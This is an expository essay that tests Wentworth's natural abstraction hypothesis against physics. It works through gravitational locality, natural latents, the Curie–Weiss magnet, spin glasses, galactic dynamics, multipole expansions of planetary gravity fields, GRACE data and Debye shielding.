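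Both examples use empty AdS. The real universe has no reflecting wall, and its expansion is accelerating, which AdS does not allow. It is also full of matter, which makes a big difference.

### Landmarks and observers

General relativity has no fixed grid of places and times, so physicists must locate an event relative to something else. They call this *dressing* the event. For example, they might define one flash of light as happening at noon on a clock at the boundary, and another as happening when a particular star explodes. Resetting the boundary clock changes when the first flash happens relative to the rest of the interior, but does not affect the second. In quantum mechanics, the total energy is the operator that produces these shifts in time. It therefore commutes with the operator for the second flash but not the first, so the boundary protocol detects nothing in the second case.

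Bahiru, Papadodimas and their collaborators proposed operators of this second kind in *State-dressed local operators in the AdS/CFT correspondence* (2022). Geng and colleagues construct more explicit examples using matter in the interior as the landmark, and show that their detection protocol fails if there is enough of this matter. With too little, the protocol still succeeds some of the time. They compare this requirement to hiding an electric charge, which takes a larger opposite charge nearby.

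The landmark can also be a clock or an observer. Geng and colleagues build a clock from the closely spaced energy levels of the interior, and it becomes perfect as the entropy goes to infinity. Raju (2025) reports in a talk abstract, *Holographic observers for time band algebras*, that when AdS contains a macroscopic observer, one can coarsen the boundary measurements so that they leave room for independent measurements inside. The observer's characteristics limit the resolution.

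These results matter a great deal for natural abstraction, because mice, cats and gears exist in a world full of landmarks. When an animal moves a stone, it uses energy that was already in its body, so the total energy measured from far away doesn't change. The case for hidden information being available at the boundary is strongest in an almost empty universe, where abstractions aren't needed.

Donnelly and Giddings (2018), in *Gravitational splitting at first order*, reach a compatible result by a different method. They agree that the state space of gravity does not factorise, even when gravity is very weak. But they show that, to leading order, one can store quantum information in a region so that outside measurements reveal only ten numbers: the total energy, three components each of momentum and angular momentum, and three related quantities that describe the motion of the centre of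 mass. These numbers are a low-dimensional summary in the strict sense, but the result applies to information stored in a particular way, and an ordinary lump of matter can reveal more through its field. Donnelly and Giddings (2017) also argue that effects beyond the weak-gravity approximation probably modify how information divides into regions.

If locality is only approximate, how badly does the Telephone Theorem fail? Suppose each layer is an imperfect blanket, so that I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) is a small number ε instead of zero. The same identity that proves the theorem then gives

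I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ) + ε.

Information about the source can now increase by at most ε per layer. If ε is 10⁻⁴⁰ bits, a billion layers could add no more than 10⁻³¹ bits. Over infinitely many layers the increases could add up, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a limit. This makes the exact statement fragile, but it is still quite safe to use in any realistic case. Nobody has calculated ε for gravity, but the difficulty of the measurements suggests that it is tiny for anything an animal or a machine could observe.

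This also makes the commenter's explanation look incomplete. Nonlocal equations may well be hard to use, but local equations would not give the right answers just because they are easier to use.

### The area bound

Another argument against locality starts from how much a region can contain. *Localizing quantum information* (2026) describes the *holographic principle*, which limits the entropy of a region by the area of a surface around it. One version treats the number of independent quantum states of a region, N, as finite and sets

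ln N = A/4,

where A is the area in units of the Planck length squared. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. The usual explanation is that anyone who tried to pack in more would need so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. Not all physicists begin from a finite number of states, and some recent work allows infinitely many.

For a sphere of radius one metre, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits. The sphere has room for about 10¹⁰⁵ cubes one Planck length across. If each cube held one independent bit, the total would exceed the bound by a factor of more than 10³⁴. So if the bound is right, an interaction graph with an independent variable at every point of space cannot describe the world exactly, however sparse its edges are.

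The bound has no practical effect on everyday objects. The air in the same sphere has an entropy of a few times 10²⁷ bits, more than forty orders of magnitude below the limit. The bound fits well with Markov blankets, since it implies that the information in a region is at most proportional to its surface area. But a limit of 10⁷⁰ bits is too large to give any reason to expect that a few numbers about the air, such as its temperature and pressure, will be enough for a distant observer.

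## The view that summaries do not depend on sparse interaction

Under Newton's law, every planet pulls on every other, yet astronomers can predict the solar system from a few dozen numbers. This suggests that good summaries can exist even when everything acts on everything else. If so, the abstraction argument may not need physics to be local. Some of Wentworth's later work fits this view because it defines a good summary without referring to interactions.

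### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent, or hidden explanatory variable, *natural* over some observed variables if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: the observed variables are independent of each other, given the latent.
- *Redundancy*: each observed variable is enough by itself to determine the latent.

One of their examples is a gas at equilibrium whose temperature is uncertain. Someone who measures any large chunk of the gas learns the temperature of all of it, which gives redundancy. Once they know the temperature, the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about a chunk some distance away, which gives mediation.

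Neither condition involves an interaction graph. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observed variables as separated in space or time, but their proofs don't use that separation.

Their main theorem states that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. To see why in the exact case, suppose Λ makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and Λ′ can be read off either X₁ alone or X₂ alone. Given Λ, the reading from X₁ must be independent of the reading from X₂. But the two readings are always equal, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so Λ determines Λ′.

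Every other mediator therefore determines a natural latent, which makes the natural latent the smallest mediator. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that is. No other kind of latent guarantees this, since the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent. This result is much closer than the Telephone Theorem to the claim that different minds converge on the same concepts.

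The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting which face comes up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always agree. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, so by the theorem the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Single flips would work badly, because one flip gives little information about the bias. Grouping many observations into a few large chunks usually gives much tighter bounds.

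However, the theorem only describes what happens if a natural latent exists. Local interaction with noise at each step might be one reason such latents exist, but there are others.

### A magnet in which every spin acts on every other

The Curie–Weiss model is about the simplest model of a magnet. Kirsch (2019), in *The Curie-Weiss model*, describes it as N spins, each equal to +1 or −1, in which every spin interacts equally with all the others. If S is the sum of the spins, the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

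exp(bJS²/2N),

where J is the strength of the coupling and b is the inverse temperature, so that b is large when the magnet is cold. The interaction graph is as dense as possible. No set of other spins can screen off one spin from another, because the two still act on each other directly when all the rest are fixed.

Adding one variable changes this completely. A standard Gaussian integral gives

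exp(bJS²/2N) = √(N/2πbJ) ∫ exp(−Ny²/2bJ) exp(yS) dy.

The left side contains S², which multiplies every spin by every other, but the right side contains only S, so exp(yS) is a product with one factor for each spin. If we treat y as a random variable, the spins are therefore exactly independent given y. Each is +1 with probability eʸ/(eʸ + e⁻ʸ), so its mean is tanh(y). Hochstättler, Kirsch and Warzel prove this in *Semicircle law for a matrix ensemble with dependent entries* (2014) and remark that physics textbooks contain it in a somewhat hidden form.

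The variable y behaves like a magnetic field that all the spins share, although it isn't an extra physical ingredient. Given the spins, y equals bJ times their average, plus Gaussian noise with variance bJ/N. The spins would not be exactly independent given y without this noise, because their exact sum could then be calculated from y, and someone who also knew all the spins but one could work out the last one.

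Summing over all the spins gives the probability density of y, which is proportional to

exp(−N[y²/2bJ − ln cosh(y)]).

When N is large, y is almost certainly very close to a value that minimises the bracket. Setting the derivative to zero gives y/bJ = tanh(y). If m = tanh(y) is the mean spin, then y = bJm, and so

m = tanh(bJm).

If bJ is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0. If bJ is above 1, there are also two solutions of equal size and opposite sign, and the field settles near one of them. At bJ = 1.5 the mean spin is about ±0.86, so 93% of the spins point the same way.

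Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are easy to check for the magnet, although it is not one of their examples. If we divide the spins into two halves and treat each half as one observed variable, the field y satisfies mediation exactly, at any temperature. It doesn't quite satisfy redundancy, because y has infinitely many decimal places and a finite number of spins reveals only the first few.

At bJ = 1.5, a cruder latent, the direction in which most of the spins point, does better. A random sample of 11 spins from a large magnet gives the wrong direction about once in 24,000 tries, and half of the magnet practically never does. Knowing the direction also makes the halves nearly independent, leaving only about 0.045 bits of mutual information between them, an amount that doesn't grow with the size of the magnet. A single bit is therefore an approximate natural latent for a system in which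 every spin acts on every other.

The table shows how the answer changes with temperature for a magnet of 10²⁴ spins. The sizes of the average spin follow from limit theorems that Kirsch proves, and the figures in bits are estimates based on the same distributions.

| bJ | Typical size of the average spin | Bits the two halves share | Approximate natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 0.085 | None needed |
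| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | About 19 | The average spin, to within about 10⁻¹² |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.045 | The direction of the majority |

In the middle row, the average spin varies about a million times more than the error in estimating it from either half. The summary is still one number, but about 19 bits of it matter.

One variable is enough here because every entry of the magnet's coupling matrix is the same, so the matrix has rank one and a single shared field accounts for all of it. Making electric forces local took a field with a value at every site because the matrix of direct couplings between charges has full rank. *Limit Theorems for Multi-Group Curie-Weiss Models via the Method of Moments* (2021) covers intermediate cases by dividing the spins into M groups, with different couplings within and between them, and using M fields. The number of variables needed depends on how many distinct patterns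 the couplings have, not on how many edges the graph has.

### De Finetti's theorem

The magnet has a small summary because its spins are interchangeable. A sequence of variables is *exchangeable* if shuffling the variables leaves all the probabilities unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, as Hochstättler and colleagues state it, any infinite exchangeable sequence of +1s and −1s is a mixture of independent sequences. This means that the variables are all independent once a hidden number, like the bias of a coin, is known.

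If we split such a sequence into two infinite halves, we can recover the hidden number exactly from either half by taking the long-run average of its terms. The number is therefore an exact natural latent over the halves. This result seems stronger than anything locality provides on its own, and it requires no assumption about which variables act on which.

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Take two spins that always point in opposite directions. Shuffling them changes nothing, but they can't be independent given a shared mean t, because the average of their product would then be the average of t², which is never negative, and their product is always −1. Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2007), in *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions*, show that the Curie–Weiss magnet is a mixture of independent spins at every size if the interaction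 favors alignment, but never if it favors opposite spins. Adding an interaction among triples of spins, with a strength that stays fixed as the number of spins N grows, also rules out such a mixture once N is large enough.

In the Ising model, the spins sit on a grid and only neighbours interact, so its graph is sparse. *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) points out that the Ising model has no mixture of this kind. Of the two models, only the Curie-Weiss model, whose graph is dense, has an exact summary in one variable, although distant blocks of an Ising magnet may still have a good approximate one.

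However, most objects lack this symmetry. Swapping an atom in a cat's eye with one in its liver makes a difference, and a small sample of its atoms would not show that it was a cat. The theorem applies better to a large population of cats, where different random samples provide roughly the same general facts. It might therefore help to explain why people share the concept of a cat, but it doesn't help much with summarising a particular cat.

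### Stars in a galaxy

Gravity is a more realistic test, since it weakens with distance and the bodies have different positions. But it weakens slowly. In a uniform cloud of stars, the number of stars in a given direction at distance r grows as r², while the pull of each falls as 1/r², so distant layers pull as hard as near ones. *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* (Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo, 2009) defines a force as long-range if its potential energy falls no faster than 1/rᵈ in d dimensions. Gravitational energy falls as 1/r in three dimensions, so gravity easily meets this definition.

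As a result, each star responds mainly to the combined pull of all the others. A star like the Sun four light-years away would accelerate the Sun by about 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared. The Galaxy accelerates the Sun about two thousand times more. The exact position of any one star therefore has very little effect on the rest.

Physicists use this to replace the separate stars with a smooth density f(x, v, t), which gives the mass at each position x and velocity v at time t. It obeys the Vlasov equation,

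∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf − ∇Φ·∇ᵥf = 0,

where the gravitational potential Φ satisfies ∇²Φ = 4πG ∫ f dv and G is Newton's constant. The first equation means that the density stays constant along the path of a star moving through the smooth field. The second means that the stars themselves produce that field. The density f plays a similar role to y in the magnet, because the stars are nearly independent once one knows it.

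The mathematical basis for this is *propagation of chaos*, where "chaos" means statistical independence, not sensitivity to small errors. Suppose the stars start independent, each with a position and velocity drawn from f. As N goes to infinity, with the total mass fixed, any small group of stars remains independent at later times, and the Vlasov equation gives the new distribution. This happens because any one star contributes only about 1/N of the pull on another. The proof is simplest for forces that stay smooth at short distances. Newton's force grows without limit as two stars approach, which makes the mathematics harder.

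For a finite number of stars, independence eventually breaks down. A standard rough calculation shows how long this takes. A star that passes another of mass μ at distance p and speed v receives a sideways kick of about 2Gμ/pv. The kicks come from random directions, so their squares add. Over one crossing of a galaxy of radius R, the total is

(Δv)² ≈ 8N(Gμ/Rv)² ln N.

Stars in a galaxy typically have v² ≈ GNμ/R, so the fractional change in v² per crossing is about 8 ln N/N. Individual encounters therefore take about N/(8 ln N) crossings, or roughly 0.1N/ln N, to change a star's speed substantially.

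For 10¹¹ stars, this is about 500 million crossings. If each crossing takes 50 million years, the total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ years, nearly two million times the age of the universe. So the smooth description of such a galaxy is extremely accurate, even though every star pulls on every other.

### Where the smooth description falls short

The density f is much simpler than a list of 10¹¹ positions and velocities, but describing it still takes many numbers. It depends on six coordinates, and even a very coarse division of each into ten intervals gives a million values. The density also satisfies redundancy only in a limited sense. A large random sample of stars from the whole galaxy gives a good estimate of f, but the stars in one region mainly give information about f in that region.

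Galaxies also retain information about how they formed. In a box of gas, frequent collisions soon erase all information about the initial state except a few conserved quantities. Campa and colleagues explain that systems with long-range forces can instead stay out of equilibrium for a very long time, in states that may depend strongly on the initial conditions. These states last longer as the number of particles grows. The weakness of individual encounters therefore makes the smooth description accurate but also preserves more detail about the past.

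The Vlasov equation conserves infinitely many quantities. For any level, the volume of position-velocity space where f exceeds that level never changes. Much of this information becomes useless to a realistic observer, because f winds into ever finer threads that no telescope can resolve. According to Campa and colleagues, a statistical method developed by the astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell accounts for some features of the resulting states. But a galaxy's total mass and energy don't determine its structure in the way that a few numbers determine the state of a gas.

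Another difficulty is that the energies of the parts don't add up to the energy of the whole. Campa and colleagues illustrate this with a Curie–Weiss magnet whose left half points up and whose right half points down. If the coupling between spins is held at J/N, each half has energy −JN/8, but the whole has energy zero because the interaction between the halves adds JN/4. (Their own figures are twice as large because they rescale the coupling to the size of each half.) With short-range forces, the interaction energy comes only from the boundary and becomes negligible in large enough systems. In this magnet, it grows in proportion to N, just as the energies of the halves do.

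The temperature of a gas is one of the clearest examples of a natural latent, but the usual explanation of why it is a good summary depends on forces having a short range. Suppose a small part of a system has energy E₁ and the rest has energy E₂. The textbook derivation assumes that the total energy is E₁ + E₂, and it follows that the rest affects the part only through its temperature. With long-range forces, this assumption can fail however large the system is.

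Gravity can even make temperature misleading. For a cluster of stars in a steady state, the virial theorem relates the average kinetic energy K to the average potential energy U by 2K + U = 0. The total energy is then

E = K + U = −K.

If the cluster loses energy, K must rise, so the stars move faster and the cluster gets hotter, which means its heat capacity is negative. Similarly, a satellite that loses energy to the upper atmosphere sinks into a lower orbit and speeds up. If the cluster were in contact with a large heat bath at the same temperature, any small loss of heat would make it hotter than the bath, and it would lose still more. Campa and colleagues explain that an isolated system with long-range forces can therefore have stable states that don't occur at any fixed temperature.

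### Random couplings

A dense graph does not guarantee a small summary either. In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model that resembles the Curie–Weiss magnet, except that the coupling between each pair of spins is a separate random number, positive or negative, with a typical size of 1/√N. It models a *spin glass*, a material whose magnetic atoms have conflicting interactions. For example, the energy may be lower when a first spin aligns with a second, when the second aligns with a third, and when the first and third point in opposite directions, but no arrangement can meet all three conditions.

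The number of shared fields needed to simplify a model depends on the eigenvalues of its coupling matrix, which measure how strongly each independent pattern of spins contributes to the energy. The Curie–Weiss matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue. Hochstättler and colleagues recall Wigner's result that the eigenvalues of a random matrix like this model's spread out between −2 and 2 in the shape of a semicircle. No small set of patterns dominates, so the method that worked for the magnet would need about as many fields here as there are spins.

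This shows only that one method fails, but estimating the information the two halves share supports a stronger conclusion. Any latent that makes the halves independent must carry at least that much information, by the data processing inequality. When b is small, two spins in opposite halves have a correlation of about bJᵢⱼ, where Jᵢⱼ is their coupling, and so have about ½(bJᵢⱼ)² nats of mutual information. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) There are N²/4 such pairs, and Jᵢⱼ² averages 1/N, so the halves share roughly b²N/8 nats in total.

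At b = 0.5, after a correction for higher powers of b, this is about 0.04 bits per spin. The halves of a spin glass with 10²⁴ spins would share about 4 × 10²² bits, which is more than a few numbers of ordinary precision can hold. The halves of the uniform magnet share 0.085 bits at bJ = 0.5. Both models have an edge between every pair of spins, so the density of the graph can't explain the difference.

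It's less clear how much this would matter to an agent. The estimate assumes that someone knows all of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ couplings. Someone who knows only that the couplings are random, with either sign equally likely, learns nothing about one half from a snapshot of the other, but can still predict bulk properties such as the energy per spin quite accurately. The spin glass is a clear counterexample to the idea that dense interaction always averages out, but an observer with limited knowledge might never notice the information that simple summaries of it omit.

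### Variables that predict themselves

Natural latents concern what different parts of a system have in common, whereas a physicist who commented on Chan, Lang and Jenner's review emphasised prediction. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that variables such as temperature and pressure are important because of conservation laws, but added that physicists value them mostly for prediction, because they have *closed* equations of motion. Their future depends only on their own present values, perhaps with some added randomness. The future of most other variables also depends on countless details that they leave out.

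The average spin of the Curie–Weiss magnet has a closed equation. Suppose each spin, at random moments, takes a new value with the probabilities set by the current field bJm. For a very large magnet and a suitable unit of time,

dm/dt = tanh(bJm) − m.

Predicting m does not require knowing which spins point up. The average stops changing when m = tanh(bJm), the condition derived from the integral over y.

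The Vlasov equation is closed too, but only for the whole function f. If astronomers try to use fewer variables, the equation for the density of stars at each place contains the average velocity there. The equation for the average velocity contains the spread of velocities, the equation for the spread contains a further average, and so on endlessly. In a gas, frequent collisions between neighbouring molecules keep the velocities at each place very close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density, the temperature and the three components of average velocity are then enough to describe the gas at each point. Stars in a galaxy hardly ever have close encounters, so astronomers have to keep track of f or make an extra assumption about the spread.

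## How much does a static field reveal about its source?

Because close encounters are so rare, an astronomer predicting the Sun's path through the galaxy can also treat the other stars as point masses, an example Wentworth uses in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The arrangement of matter inside a distant star hardly affects the Sun's path, so the astronomer can replace a description of the star's roughly 10⁵⁷ particles with four numbers, its total mass and the three coordinates of its centre of mass.

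The space between stars is almost empty, so if a small summary of a distant star works, it can't be because many noisy layers of matter have removed the details. Physicists use a standard tool, the multipole expansion, to calculate how well the summary works.

### The multipole expansion

Suppose a body of mass M fits inside a sphere of radius a, and an observer is at a distance r from the centre, outside the sphere. Each small piece of the body contributes to the gravitational potential in proportion to one over its distance from the observer. If the piece is at distance s from the centre, and γ is the angle at the centre between the piece and the observer, then

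1/distance = 1/√(r² − 2rs cos γ + s²) = (1/r) Σ (s/r)ˡ Pₗ(cos γ),

where the sum runs over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Pₗ are the Legendre polynomials. The first three are 1, cos γ and ½(3cos²γ − 1), and none of them is ever larger than 1 in size. Adding up all the pieces gives one term for each order l, and the first three orders have names.

- *Monopole* (l = 0): the total mass, which gives the familiar potential of a point mass.
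- *Dipole* (l = 1): the mass times the position of the centre of mass, which takes three numbers. It vanishes if one measures from the centre of mass itself.
- *Quadrupole* (l = 2): five numbers that describe the simplest departures from roundness, such as a bulge at the equator.

Describing the term of order l takes 2l + 1 numbers, called multipole moments. Since s never exceeds a, that term is at most (a/r)ˡ times the monopole term.

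For a star the size of the Sun four light-years away, r/a is about 54 million, so the quadrupole term is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the monopole term. If this extra pull always pointed the same way, and chaos did not amplify its effects, it would move the Sun by less than 9,000 kilometres over the age of the universe. Real stars are nearly round, so the actual effect is much smaller, and treating the star as a point mass is an extremely good approximation.

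### Counting the moments

An observer who measures the potential to a relative precision e cannot detect a term smaller than e. The terms that might matter are therefore those with (a/r)ˡ ≥ e, which means orders up to

L = ln(1/e) / ln(r/a).

With L rounded down to a whole number, the number of moments up to order L is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2L + 1) = (L + 1)². The table gives this number for two levels of precision.

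| Distance, r/a | Moments at e = 10⁻² | Moments at e = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,401 | about 47,500 |
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 60 | 4 | 36 |
| 54 million | 1 | 4 |

The last entry is exactly Wentworth's summary, a mass and a position. Near the body, the rule slightly undercounts the moments needed, because many terms that are each too small to detect can add up to a detectable total. At r/a = 1.1, keeping the sum of the omitted terms below 10⁻⁹ could require about 59,000 moments.

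Counting moments also overstates what the distant observer knows, because they can measure the higher moments only crudely. Adding up the detectable digits of each moment gives at most about 340 bits at 60 radii and about 470,000 bits at 1.1 radii.

Without noise, the field would lose no information with distance. Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, recall that the potential on any closed surface around a body determines the potential everywhere farther out. Every enclosing sphere gives the same moments, so each moment is a deterministic constraint of the kind in the Telephone Theorem, and an exact field carries infinitely many of them to any distance. The potential is also so smooth outside the body that exact values on a small patch of a sphere would determine the rest. This link with Wentworth's theorem is an inference, but it gives a different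 reason why the summary is small, which is that the high-order terms weaken with distance until they fall below the observer's measurement error. The derivation doesn't use dynamical locality, and it works equally well for Newton's instantaneous force.

Observers in different directions also need the same numbers, which fits the claim that different minds converge. With gravity, all distant observers use the total mass first, and those who need more detail add moments from the same list. Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* reports a weaker version of this in a numerical test of a linear model. Three numbers about one region probably carried everything relevant to either of two distant regions, and two of the three were nearly identical for both.

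### The Earth from close up

The Earth is much rounder than the worst case that the bound covers. Its largest coefficient after the monopole describes the bulge at the equator, and Abd-Elmotaal's *Evaluation of the EGM2008 Geopotential Model for Egypt* gives its value as −4.84 × 10⁻⁴. In the units geodesists use, this means the bulge changes the potential at the surface by at most about 0.1%. At the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, the effect is 3,600 times weaker. The Earth's other coefficients are at least about two hundred times smaller than this one, so the nine numbers up to the quadrupole give the potential at the Moon to one part in 10⁹, compared with the 36 numbers that the bound allowed for.

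Describing the field near the ground takes many more numbers. *The Development and Evaluation of the Earth Gravitational Model 2008 (EGM2008)*, by Pavlis, Holmes and colleagues, describes a model with all the moments up to order 2159, about 4.7 million of them. It resolves features about nine kilometres across. A model from 1952 stopped at order 8, which takes only 81 numbers. The number grew because geodesists had much better measurements and more uses for the detail.

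Most of that detail is undetectable from orbit. The two satellites of the GRACE mission, launched in 2002, flew about 500 kilometres up, where r/a is only 1.08. At that height, a term of order 180 is about 800,000 times weaker than at the surface, and one of order 2159 is about 10⁷¹ times weaker. According to Pavlis and colleagues, GRACE data alone support models up to order 180, or about 33,000 numbers. They took the finer detail from land and aircraft surveys and from radar measurements of the sea surface, and filled some gaps with estimates based on the shape of the terrain.

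On the surface itself, a/r is 1 and its powers don't shrink, so the bound is useless. *On the properties of the potential and the spherical harmonic expansions* (Costin, Costin and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest sphere around a planet's centre of mass that contains the whole planet. It proves that along any line out from the centre, the terms at this sphere shrink at least as fast as l^(−3/2), and that no faster rate holds for all planets. If the constant in front is about 1, the terms fall to 10⁻⁹ only at order one million, and reaching that order would take a trillion moments. If the planet has a single sharp highest peak of a suitable shape, the terms shrink as l^(−5/2), and the same estimate gives about 16 million moments. Nearly all of a planet's surface lies below the sphere, where the series generally doesn't converge.

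GRACE was most useful for measuring changes. Rodell and Reager explain in *Water Cycle Science Enabled by the GRACE and GRACE-FO Satellite Missions* that one satellite followed the other 100 to 220 kilometres behind, while microwaves tracked the gap to within about a micrometre. Extra mass on the ground pulls on the leading satellite first, which changes the gap. Scientists used these changes to make monthly maps of where mass had moved, and over land most of what moves is water. The maps showed how fast farmers were draining the groundwater under a region of northern India where more than 100 million people live.

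A centimetre of water over 150,000 square kilometres, about the area of Nepal, weighs 1.5 billion tonnes. That is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the Earth's mass, so a precision of 10⁻⁹ is far too coarse for some practical questions. An area of 150,000 square kilometres is roughly the smallest that GRACE could resolve at middle latitudes, and its measurements combine groundwater, soil moisture, snow and lakes into one total. JPL, the NASA laboratory, distributes a version with 4,551 independent estimates of mass change, about as many as there are moments up to order 66. Satellites can therefore get useful information about water from gravity, but only as totals over large regions, not for individual wells.

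### Interiors that look the same from outside

Better instruments would reveal more moments, but even knowing every moment exactly would leave most of the interior unknown. The simplest example is Newton's shell theorem. A uniform spherical shell attracts anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. The multipole expansion gives a quick proof, because every Pₗ except P₀ averages to zero over a sphere, leaving only the monopole. A planet made of uniform spherical layers therefore has the same outside field as a point of the same mass. If someone hollowed out such a planet and packed the material evenly into a dense crust, its moons would keep the same orbits. In general relativity, even a pulsating star has an unchanging outside field, as long as it stays spherical.

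Yurtsever and colleagues prove a more general result for bodies of any shape. If χ is any smooth function that is zero outside the body, adding ∇²χ to the density adds 4πGχ to the potential. This is also zero outside, so no outside measurement of gravity can detect the change. Some of the added density is negative, which is possible if there is enough ordinary matter to subtract it from. Infinitely many density distributions therefore produce the same outside field. They explain that the outside field is determined by its values over a surface, which are a function of two variables, while the density is a function of three.

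Counting averages shows the same mismatch. The density has six second-order averages, of x², y², z², xy, yz and xz over the mass, but the quadrupole depends on only five combinations of them. It doesn't depend on the sixth, the average squared distance from the centre, which measures how concentrated the mass is and changes when someone hollows out a planet. Up to order 100, there are 176,851 averages of this kind, and the field depends on 10,201 combinations of them.

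Geologists who use gravity measurements to look for ore or oil face this problem. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) notes that vastly different densities can produce the same measured acceleration. If the density of a buried object is known in advance, the measurements determine its shape uniquely under certain conditions. Hydrologists make a similar assumption when they read GRACE maps. Boergens, Dahle and colleagues define "equivalent water height" as the mass change per unit area, treated as if it came entirely from a uniform layer of water. A layer is a convenient choice because, as Costin and colleagues show, only one distribution of mass over their enclosing sphere matches a given outside field.

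For natural abstraction, this is a stronger loss of information than noise can cause. In classical physics, a moon that interacts with a planet only through static gravity responds only to the planet's multipole moments, so nothing else about the interior would help someone predict the moon's orbit, however precise their instruments are. But earthquakes and volcanoes reveal some of the detail that static gravity hides.

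### Shielding

The multipole expansion also applies to electric charges, because their force follows the same inverse-square law. But charges have two signs, and where they can move freely, they screen each other's fields much more than distance alone weakens them.

Suppose someone puts a positive charge Q into salt water. Negative ions drift towards it and positive ions drift away, until their thermal motion balances the pull. Far from Q there are n ions of each sign per cubic metre, each with a charge of size q. At a place where the potential is φ, Boltzmann's law gives a density of n e^(−qφ/kT) for the positive ions and n e^(qφ/kT) for the negative ones, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If qφ is much smaller than kT, the net charge density is about −2nq²φ/kT. Gauss's law then becomes

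∇²φ = φ/λ², with λ = √(εkT / 2nq²),

where ε measures how much the water itself weakens electric fields. The solution that fades at large distances is

φ = (Q / 4πεr) e^(−r/λ).

The first factor is the ordinary potential of a charge, and the second is the effect of the ions. The length λ is the *Debye length*. In water at room temperature with about six grams of table salt per litre, it is about one nanometre, so at a distance of one micrometre the ions weaken the potential by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In seawater the formula gives about 0.4 nanometres, which is close to the size of a water molecule, so treating the ions as a smooth cloud is a rather crude approximation. Thin plasmas have much longer Debye lengths. In the solar wind near the Earth, with about five million ions and as many electrons per cubic metre at 100,000 degrees, it is about seven metres.

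Shielding removes even the monopole. The cloud of ions has a total charge of −Q, so the flux through a large sphere around both the charge and the cloud is practically zero. A distant observer measuring the electric field gets no usable numbers about the charge, whereas an unshielded charge would give at least one. This applies only to static fields, since light passes easily through clear water and thin plasma. Shielding explains why electricity, though vastly stronger than gravity between particles, has so little direct effect between large objects.

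Nothing can shield gravity like this, because all mass is positive and masses attract each other. If someone built a shell of matter around a star, the shell would add to the pull outside. Repeating the derivation for a gas of massive particles shows what goes wrong. The gas becomes denser where the potential is lower, and if one leaves out the pull of the uniform background, as astronomers customarily do, the equation becomes

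∇²φ = −φ/λ²,

with a different λ. The minus sign means that the solutions oscillate instead of dying away exponentially, and a large enough cloud of gas collapses under its own weight. Matter that gathers around a mass strengthens its field. The moments of a planet or a star therefore remain available at any distance to an observer with enough precision, while the static moments of a charge in salt water are gone within a few nanometres.

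### Fast calculation as a test

Programmers who simulate galaxies depend on multipole summaries to finish their calculations. A million stars form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a direct calculation must compute every pair at every step. For N stars, the fast multipole method cuts the work from roughly N² operations to roughly N (Cruz 2008, *Characterization of the errors of the Fast Multipole Method approximation*).

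The method divides space into cells, and the cells into smaller cells. It calculates the moments of the smallest cells and combines them to get the moments of the larger ones. When two cells are far enough apart for their size, the method uses the moments of one to derive a simple formula for the force anywhere inside the other. It passes these formulas down to the smaller cells and finally to the individual stars. It calculates forces directly only between stars in nearby cells. The number of moments per cell depends on the precision and on the ratio of distance to size, as in the table, but not on how many stars the cell contains. Once the moments are calculated, using them for a distant cell takes no more work for a cell of a thousand stars than for one of ten.

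Dehnen (2014), in *A fast multipole method for stellar dynamics*, reports relative force errors of about 10⁻⁷ and a computing time that grows as N^0.87, where N is the number of stars. Ten times as many stars take about seven times as long, compared with a hundred times as long for direct summation. Above about 100,000 particles, his program on an ordinary 16-core machine was faster than direct summation on a graphics processor. Cruz ran about 1,000 calculations to measure errors in practice, because most earlier work gave only theoretical limits.

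This is good practical evidence that summaries don't need a sparse interaction graph. The method also doesn't rely on noise or chaos to make the distant details irrelevant. It has to work for all the cells at once, so its success can't come from a few favorable cases. But the program keeps every star's position and goes back to the individual stars whenever they are close together, so it never fully replaces a cell with its summary.

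### Moments and concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that people's everyday concepts are the summaries, but gravity supports this claim much less. The same far field has several equally good descriptions, such as a list of moments or a layer of mass on a sphere. *2HOT* (2013), which describes a program for simulating the universe, mentions another, a set of imaginary particles that reproduces the far field of many real ones. Physics determines what information reaches a distant observer, but it doesn't favor any of these descriptions.

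The choice mattered to the people who used GRACE. Rodell and Reager recall that the mission first delivered its monthly results as lists of coefficients, and that few hydrologists, if any, knew the mathematics. Many more began to use the data after geodesists put it on a map grid. The geodesists had worried about doing this because the value in a single grid square means nothing by itself, and users have to average over a large region. If the hypothesis is only about information, Wentworth could fairly reply that a list and a map with the same information are the same abstraction in two notations. But if it is also supposed to predict which concepts a mind will find easy to use, the notation matters a lot.

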